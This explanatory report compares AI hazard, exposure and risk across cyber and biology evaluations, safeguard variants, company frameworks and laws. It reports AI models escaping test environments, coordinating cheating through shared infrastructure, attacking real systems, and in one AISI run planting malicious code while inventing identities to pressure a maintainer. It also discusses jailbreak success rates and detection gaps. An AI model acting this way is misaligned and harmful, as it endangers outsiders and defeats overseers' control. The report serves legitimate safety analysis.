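Irregular and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on different targets, so their results do not necessarily conflict, even though only AISI saw it defeat a hardened target. Both were judging hazard, so differences in exposure cannot explain why the results differed. AISI's target, Zero Energy, was easier than intended. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

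Some of these differences could have helped the models and others hindered them. A smaller network, for example, has fewer ways in but is easier to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure breaking in separately from moving around afterwards. AISI calls the current results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing power, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

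Zero Energy still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had gathered a little evidence about detection in July, when it ran several models against a copy of its own research platform. It reported that one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the models' activity as a security event. This was only one product, and AISI also ran a more advanced monitor, but the result suggests that an organisation can have a defensive tool and still miss an attack.

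The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is a reasonable inference from a hazard result, since a greater hazard means a greater risk if exposure stays the same. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody could work out from 23 successful runs how much the risk to a given company had grown.

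### Attacks by people who use AI

For a while, recorded attacks did not match official warnings about AI and hacking. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued security patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. On November 3 the head of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of known vulnerabilities.

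Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two November statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI more often without carrying out more successful attacks overall. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents in which attackers used AI agents. One such agent was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same agent.

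These attacks differ from AISI's tests in that the attackers mostly used cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools their agents used gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents did make the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

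The attacks therefore cannot show whether a public release of Mythos Preview would have been a disaster. They are better evidence about exposure. Many organisations evidently have weaknesses that a cheap agent can find, so AISI's undefended ranges were more realistic than they might seem. But the NCSC says that the agents are noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. For now, that supports the critics' optimism about well-run organisations, but not about careless ones.

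Even this conclusion is tentative, because investigators are most likely to find the noisiest attacks. If some attackers already have stealthier agents, their victims may not know they were attacked. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect. Analysts also can't estimate the risk from a "marked rise", which gives no rate. They would need to know how many organisations attackers tried to break into with AI, how many attempts succeeded, how much the damage cost, and how much of that damage would have happened without AI.

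### When models under test reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, some of the exposure came from the tests themselves, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin's September report.

There was a warning sign before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their means of communication, which they later used during the break-in.

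Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

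On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its testers had been comparing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

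Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and reused. AISI also says it does not know how strong this propensity is in other settings, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

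AISI's agents had internet access because AISI gave it to them, not because they escaped from their test environment as OpenAI's models did. AISI allowed this because a real attacker would have internet access, and it also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Both choices are normal when eliciting capabilities, but together they exposed outsiders to models that no ordinary customer could use in that form. A restricted release offers little protection against this, since official testers are among the first to get access.

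AISI identified several mistakes in its own work. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within the agent's limits. Agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way, so the error does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reassess it soon enough.

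### What AISI changed before resuming

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1 it had made three changes and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI tightened its controls on internet access, which its staff must now justify for each evaluation. It began monitoring tests to flag or block actions outside the agreed limits. It also changed how it designs evaluations, so that staff assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could reach. As part of this change, AISI promised extra checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

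These precautions reduce the exposure a test creates, but they can also make the test less realistic. AISI had originally allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools an attacker would use. Thesis9 reports that AISI kept the internet off throughout on Zero Energy. This hardly matters for the two Astra models, which succeeded without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because an attacker using the same model would have had internet access and might have done better.

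## One model tested with and without its safeguards

AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards off. Its technical paper on those runs, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". In biology, SecureBio tested versions of the same model with all, some and none of its safeguards, so it could measure the hazard separately from one of the barriers that limit exposure to it.

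### The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI protects the model with two layers of safeguards. At the model level, refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. At the system level, the safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate programs that block requests that look hazardous. SecureBio received variants of the same underlying model with different layers switched on. The table shows how often each variant refused on one benchmark, which measures whether a model will help with a task useful for misusing biology.

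| Variant | Refusal training | Classifiers | Requests refused | What the variant reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree (never released) | Off | Off | 0% | What the model can do |
| Classifiers off, first version | On | Off | 2.1% | Whether refusal training works alone |
| Classifiers off, updated version | On | Off | 100% | Whether refusal training works alone |
| Production (three configurations) | On | On | 100% | What an ordinary customer gets |

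The railfree variant provides the best measure of the hazard because no safeguards stop it from attempting the task. It scored 69.8% on this benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. The production variants made no attempts, so anyone who had tested only those might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

A high railfree score can overstate the hazard. When SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of task, the railfree variant usually succeeded, but it used a known method that an attacker would find inconvenient.

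The safeguards seem to block access to the model's knowledge without reducing it. Four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test when SecureBio excluded the questions they refused to answer. This supports treating refusal training as a limit on exposure.

### A missing layer of protection

SecureBio's most important finding was that the first variant, with its classifiers off, refused about one in fifty requests on the benchmark. Earlier OpenAI models tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request. The variant sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then helped with the altered version. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that a user could apply the same help to the harmful version.

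SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model to the public on November 17.

Only the variant between the railfree and production variants showed that an attacker who got past the classifiers would meet almost no further resistance. The railfree variant was no better at the task than its predecessor, so the hazard had not grown. The production variants refused everything because the classifiers blocked whatever the model itself would have accepted.

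SecureBio says that second layer matters because attackers may get past the classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and because a company may switch the classifiers off for customers it trusts.

SecureBio used the same benchmark to find the problem and to confirm OpenAI's fix, so the perfect result doesn't show whether the model also became better at refusing other kinds of hazardous request. The safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol also refused this task outright, but it later refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts in BioTIER, SecureBio's broader test of refusals, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Testing the updated GPT-6.2 Astra on hazardous requests that OpenAI had not seen would be more informative than repeating the original benchmark.

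Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model may respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio tracked models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most results barely changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. That change probably made the model more useful without making it more dangerous, but a developer could loosen refusals of hazardous requests just as quickly. A test of safeguards at launch can therefore become outdated even if the model's abilities stay the same.

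Even a perfect test of the production variant would cover only part of exposure. SecureBio's refusal rates give no evidence of how many people want to misuse GPT-6.2 Astra, how often they try, or what would stop them after they got an answer.

### Gray Swan's hazard tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for dozens of them. The biological and chemical scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measure how well safeguards hold, although the tracker's home page describes the work as testing for "harmful capabilities". Each score is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, so a lower score is better.

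GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9% for biological misuse and 1.4% for chemical misuse. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, scored 6.2% and 5.7%. These figures show only that the Google model's safeguards fail more often, not that the model is at least twice as dangerous, because a model that knew almost no biology could score far worse than either and still be nearly harmless.

Gray Swan's 2.9% figure is compatible with the 100% refusal rate that SecureBio found on a single benchmark, because Gray Swan used jailbreaks, many of them from public competitions in which people try to break models.

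Even if few attempts succeed, many attackers may, because each can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be about 50% after 24 attempts and about 95% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that has failed once will often fail again and the company may close the attacker's account. Success also depends on the attacker's skill. According to Gray Swan, 4,508 participants in its competition sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 of them ever broke a model. To estimate how many attackers would get past the safeguards, analysts would need to know how skilled and persistent real attackers are.

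The tracker also records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a measure of propensity. Its title therefore uses "hazard" for at least two things other than capability. More consistent terms would help, and so would agreed methods. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

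### Trusted access with fewer safeguards

The production variant shows what the public gets, but OpenAI also offers some customers models with fewer restrictions. One is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for life sciences research. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. No automated system blocks its answers in real time.

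OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers instead. It checks whether an applicant has a legitimate scientific purpose, sound oversight and the ability to control who uses the model. Approved organisations must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI then monitors use and can withdraw access.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is at least as capable as GPT-5.5 on nearly all of OpenAI's tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, so its hazard is about the same as GPT-5.5's or somewhat greater. Far fewer people have access to it, but each of them can get more help. Whether the risk is lower than with public access depends on how often the wrong person gains access, and OpenAI describes its checks but doesn't estimate how often they fail. State-linked researchers got around Anthropic's access controls, which suggests that such failures are not negligible.

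The number of people with access can also grow while the model stays the same. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as a limited research preview in June 2026. By September 11 it had made the GPT-Rosalind series available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. A capability test from June could not measure how much the wider access increased exposure.

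GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that evaluators have concentrated on standard public versions and examined trusted access less consistently. Evaluating trusted access is the first of its priorities. Before OpenAI updated the variant with classifiers off, a trusted customer using it could have got help that the public could not, and a test of the public version would have missed the difference.

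### Open weights and the tests of gpt-oss

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) explains that a developer who has released open weights can no longer update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the model down. Attackers can turn off external filters, train the model not to refuse, and add abilities it lacked. The developer therefore has to test a variant at least as unrestricted as SecureBio's railfree one, and has to do so before release because it cannot recall the copies.

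OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models with and without safeguards before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers imitated a capable attacker. They fine-tuned gpt-oss (trained it further) to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges.

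They then compared the results with those of other models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that mattered for release:

- Could an attacker fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High", the company's threshold for serious biological, chemical or cyber capability? OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not taken it that far.
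- Would release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models? OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

Both answers are about hazard. The first compares the model with a fixed threshold, which is less reassuring than it sounds because a model can be below the threshold and still know a great deal. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was also below High but had outscored 94% of the experts on SecureBio's virology test.

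The second answer comes closer to measuring risk, because it accounts for what attackers could already use. If they have an equally capable open-weight model, another one adds little risk. But when many developers rely on this comparison, it can miss their cumulative effect. Suppose six releases in a year each raise the best open-weight score by three percentage points. Every developer could say that its own release had not substantially advanced the frontier, yet together they would have raised it by 18 points.

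Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models. They say their results contributed to the decision to release it. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but OpenAI still had to judge how much extra hazard was acceptable, which no benchmark could determine. The researchers also imitated an attacker using the methods of 2025. Later attackers may be able to draw greater capabilities from the same weights, although they will have less reason to try if better open-weight models are available.

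### A US government test of a Chinese model

One such model is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports the model's capability and safeguards separately in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI made the same comparison for narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models. On a test of building attacks from known weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

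GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result shows only how readily the model answers such questions.

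CAISI tested the safeguards only with prompts, including public jailbreaks, and did not remove the model's refusal training. It therefore treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The developer of a closed model can fix weak resistance to jailbreaks, but GLM-5.2's weights are open, so even strong resistance would have deterred only people unwilling or unable to modify them. CAISI assessed how capable the model was and how readily it complied, but did not assess risk.

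CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after anyone could download it, so it could use the results to warn defenders but not to affect the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test done earlier in the release process. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, with the weights due by July 27, so there were at most 11 days in which a worrying result could have led the company to withhold them. The institutes focused on hacking, so their assessment could not replace a test of biological capabilities. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI could have repaired that model's safeguards even after release.

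## What triggers action in company frameworks and in law

Most leading developers have published frameworks that set out in advance which test results should delay a model's release or call for stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer names the dangers it worries about, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. Such a framework triggers action in response to a hazard finding, whereas a risk threshold would respond to an estimate of harm.

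### Two kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies should adopt the kind of risk thresholds used in other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures serious enough to prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A similar threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

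A company that commits to a risk threshold in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting more risk once it has an impressive model to sell. A threshold also leaves the company free to choose whichever safeguards work best. But Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting the threshold also requires someone to decide how much harm a model's benefits can justify.

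Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would define a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues thought that regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates improved.

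A made-up calculation shows how the recommendation could work. Suppose a government will accept one extra mass-casualty biological attack per 1,000 years as a result of a model's release. Suppose also that ten people a year seriously try to make a weapon, and that one in 100 of those who succeed in the laboratory carries out such an attack. The model may then raise the laboratory success rate by at most one percentage point (0.001 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.01), so a one-point gain becomes the capability threshold. If 100 people a year tried, the threshold would be 0.1 percentage points.

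A capability threshold set this way depends on an assumption about exposure. If more people start trying to make weapons, the threshold should fall, even if no new model comes out. The threshold may also be too fine to measure, since Active Site's laboratory trial only narrowed the effect of models to a range of about 17 points.

### How three companies define their thresholds

The table compares the thresholds for biological and cyber misuse in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It leaves out OpenAI's higher "Critical" level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026.

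| Company | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse | What the company judges next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Gives beginners meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
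| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it |

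All three companies treat a threshold as the start of a risk assessment. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold would also need a probability, which OpenAI does not give.

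Google DeepMind assesses "inherent" risk, which ignores safeguards, and then "residual" risk, which takes them into account. The inherent risk assessment consists largely of capability tests, so it mostly measures hazard. For residual risk, the company may consider exposure, including how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether other public models offer the same help with weaker safeguards. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable without assessing residual risk. This is reasonable as long as the thresholds are low enough and the tests bring out the model's full ability.

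Anthropic comes closest to requiring a full risk assessment. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models. The report analyses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to quantify that risk.

Some thresholds include exposure. One of Anthropic's covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Giving an existing model more access could be enough to cross it. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research applies only once people have used a model to speed up AI development substantially.

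Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is surprising. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, though without tying them to particular safeguards. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped them, and version 3.4 has not restored them. Also in February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, reported that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic can still discuss hacking in a Risk Report, but the policy only requires it to cover the threats in its table.

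Less than two months after the rewrite, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The company had clarified at the start of April that it may pause development or deployment even when its policy doesn't require it to. A company can evidently act on a hazard it has no threshold for, but outsiders then can't tell what result would make it act again.

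### One model on either side of two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

If a model reliably found unknown flaws in well-protected office software and turned them into working attacks, OpenAI would have to rate it High, regardless of how many attackers there were. OpenAI's definition of High includes automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use.

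Google DeepMind would also have to consider what attackers would do with the model. Suppose criminals use it to raise the number of break-ins from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, each doing $200,000 of damage on average. The extra damage is $400 million a year, spread over many moderate attacks. Suppose also that the chance of a $200 billion attack on a power grid stays at 1% a year, because such an attack requires knowledge of industrial equipment that the model lacks. The model is then above OpenAI's threshold but below Google DeepMind's.

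The answer is less clear if the model raises the chance of the power grid attack to 1.1%. The expected loss from such attacks then rises by $200 million a year (0.1% of $200 billion). Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can be read in two ways. If it means any extra expected harm from severe attacks, the model has crossed the threshold. If it means that the extra expected harm must itself be severe, $200 million is probably far too little.

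The two companies may be closer in practice than these definitions suggest. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, and it mainly uses capability tests to check whether a model has reached them. Estimating expected harm from those tests requires assumptions about attackers and their targets, and the company's framework does not give figures for these.

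Because the companies' thresholds differ, OpenAI could rate a model High while Google DeepMind placed a similar one below its threshold, even if the two companies agreed completely about what both models can do.

The word "High" also causes confusion between capability and risk. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Axios reported OpenAI's statement as one about risk, under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

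### Safety levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, matched capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic modelled the ASLs loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

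Biologists rate the danger of an organism separately from the precautions needed for a particular piece of work. They sort organisms into four risk groups, mainly by how serious a disease each causes and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Despite their name, these groups largely classify hazard. Biologists then choose one of four biosafety levels for the work, from ordinary benches at Level 1 to sealed laboratories at Level 4.

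A pathogen's risk group and the biosafety level for working with it often have the same number, but they don't have to. HIV is in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories can test patients' blood for it at Biosafety Level 2. Work with large volumes of concentrated virus requires Level 3. The levels differ because the exposure differs, even though the hazard of the virus is the same.

Anthropic at first used "ASL" (AI Safety Level) to describe both models and safeguards. In October 2024 it began using capability thresholds to describe models and ASLs to describe only safeguards. It also began to allow different safeguards for the general public and for trusted users.

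Exposure also influenced Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to drop the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. For biological weapons, Anthropic was more worried about large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It judged that insiders added little to the risk because few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

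Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used ASLs only for its existing safeguards, because it found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. It now recommends that developers argue that particular groups, such as individual users and small teams, will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This argument is about risk, although Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase would be significant.

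### Safeguards for dangers that companies could not rule out

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but it had ruled out the possibility for every earlier model. The safeguards included classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

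OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology. It did so although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its plans for stronger safeguards in June, when its models were approaching the threshold.

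Both companies acted as if a hazard existed when they had not settled whether it did. ECHA does the opposite with chemicals, classifying a substance such as glyphosate as a carcinogen only if the evidence meets its criteria. Two bodies can therefore act differently on the same evidence of a hazard because they disagree about what to do when it is inconclusive, even if neither considers exposure.

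Active Site's trial, which began about a month after Anthropic's decision, could not rule out a doubling of beginners' success rate. The companies' doubts were therefore reasonable, though the trial doesn't show that their models had crossed either threshold.

Companies have since faced the same problem with other capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It wrote in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic (2026)). Instead of relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

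OpenAI's clearest case is Astra, which Irregular and AISI tested as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused work that did not meet the new requirements.

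By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one assessment, the model had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer behind it. OpenAI announced this decision in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged the safeguards good enough for release. The two judgments are compatible because OpenAI took the safeguards into account only in the second.

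OpenAI provided much stronger evidence for the verdict on hazard than for the one on risk. On safeguards, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave the models very hard tasks with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. These results measure how often the models refuse requests or attempt such attacks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many people would try to misuse Astra or how much damage they might do despite the safeguards.

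Irregular tested the model that same month and found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", so whether the model is judged to meet the Critical capability threshold depends partly on which targets count as hardened.

The standard for safeguards was also unsettled. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work on August 18, when the company already suspected that Astra was Critical.

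### Who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A company that follows one of these frameworks sets the threshold, tests its own model, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes the framework's new lower thresholds and stronger security. But it calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

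Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation. These are good reasons to use judgement, but they don't explain why the company itself should be the one to judge.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and no longer makes that promise unilaterally. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in some circumstances, for example if it has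 a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that they are safe.

Anthropic is right that one company cannot control the total risk, but its argument also shows a weakness of basing decisions on risk. A rival's release changes how much additional risk Anthropic's own release would create, and a company under commercial pressure may welcome a reason to go ahead. The rival's release gives no reason to ignore a capability threshold, because it does not change what Anthropic's model can do.

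All three frameworks allow such comparisons with other companies' models, under different conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, show that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If a comparison plays a major part in Anthropic's decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Google DeepMind lists other models among the factors it may consider. As with gpt-oss, each release can look harmless compared with the previous one while the total danger grows.

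### What the laws require

The companies' frameworks became a foundation for regulation in the European Union, California and New York, according to GovAI. The resulting rules all use the word "risk", but they differ in how fully a company must estimate it.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and therefore imposes extra duties on its developer. This threshold is an amount of computation, not a hazard finding or a risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly as an early filter because companies can measure it easily. They also note that the Act requires risk management to be proportionate and to take account of severity and probability.

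A developer can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that signs it agrees to evaluate its models. For each systemic risk, the company also agrees to work out the scenarios through which a model could cause harm (systemic risk modelling) and to estimate how probable and severe the harm would be (systemic risk estimation).

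The code therefore requires both a hazard finding and a risk estimate, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" rather than a number. Companies normally decide whether a risk is acceptable by defining tiers of model capability, and they may add risk estimates to those tiers. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, except that the code sets no common risk threshold from which companies could derive their tiers.

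California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they address that risk. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

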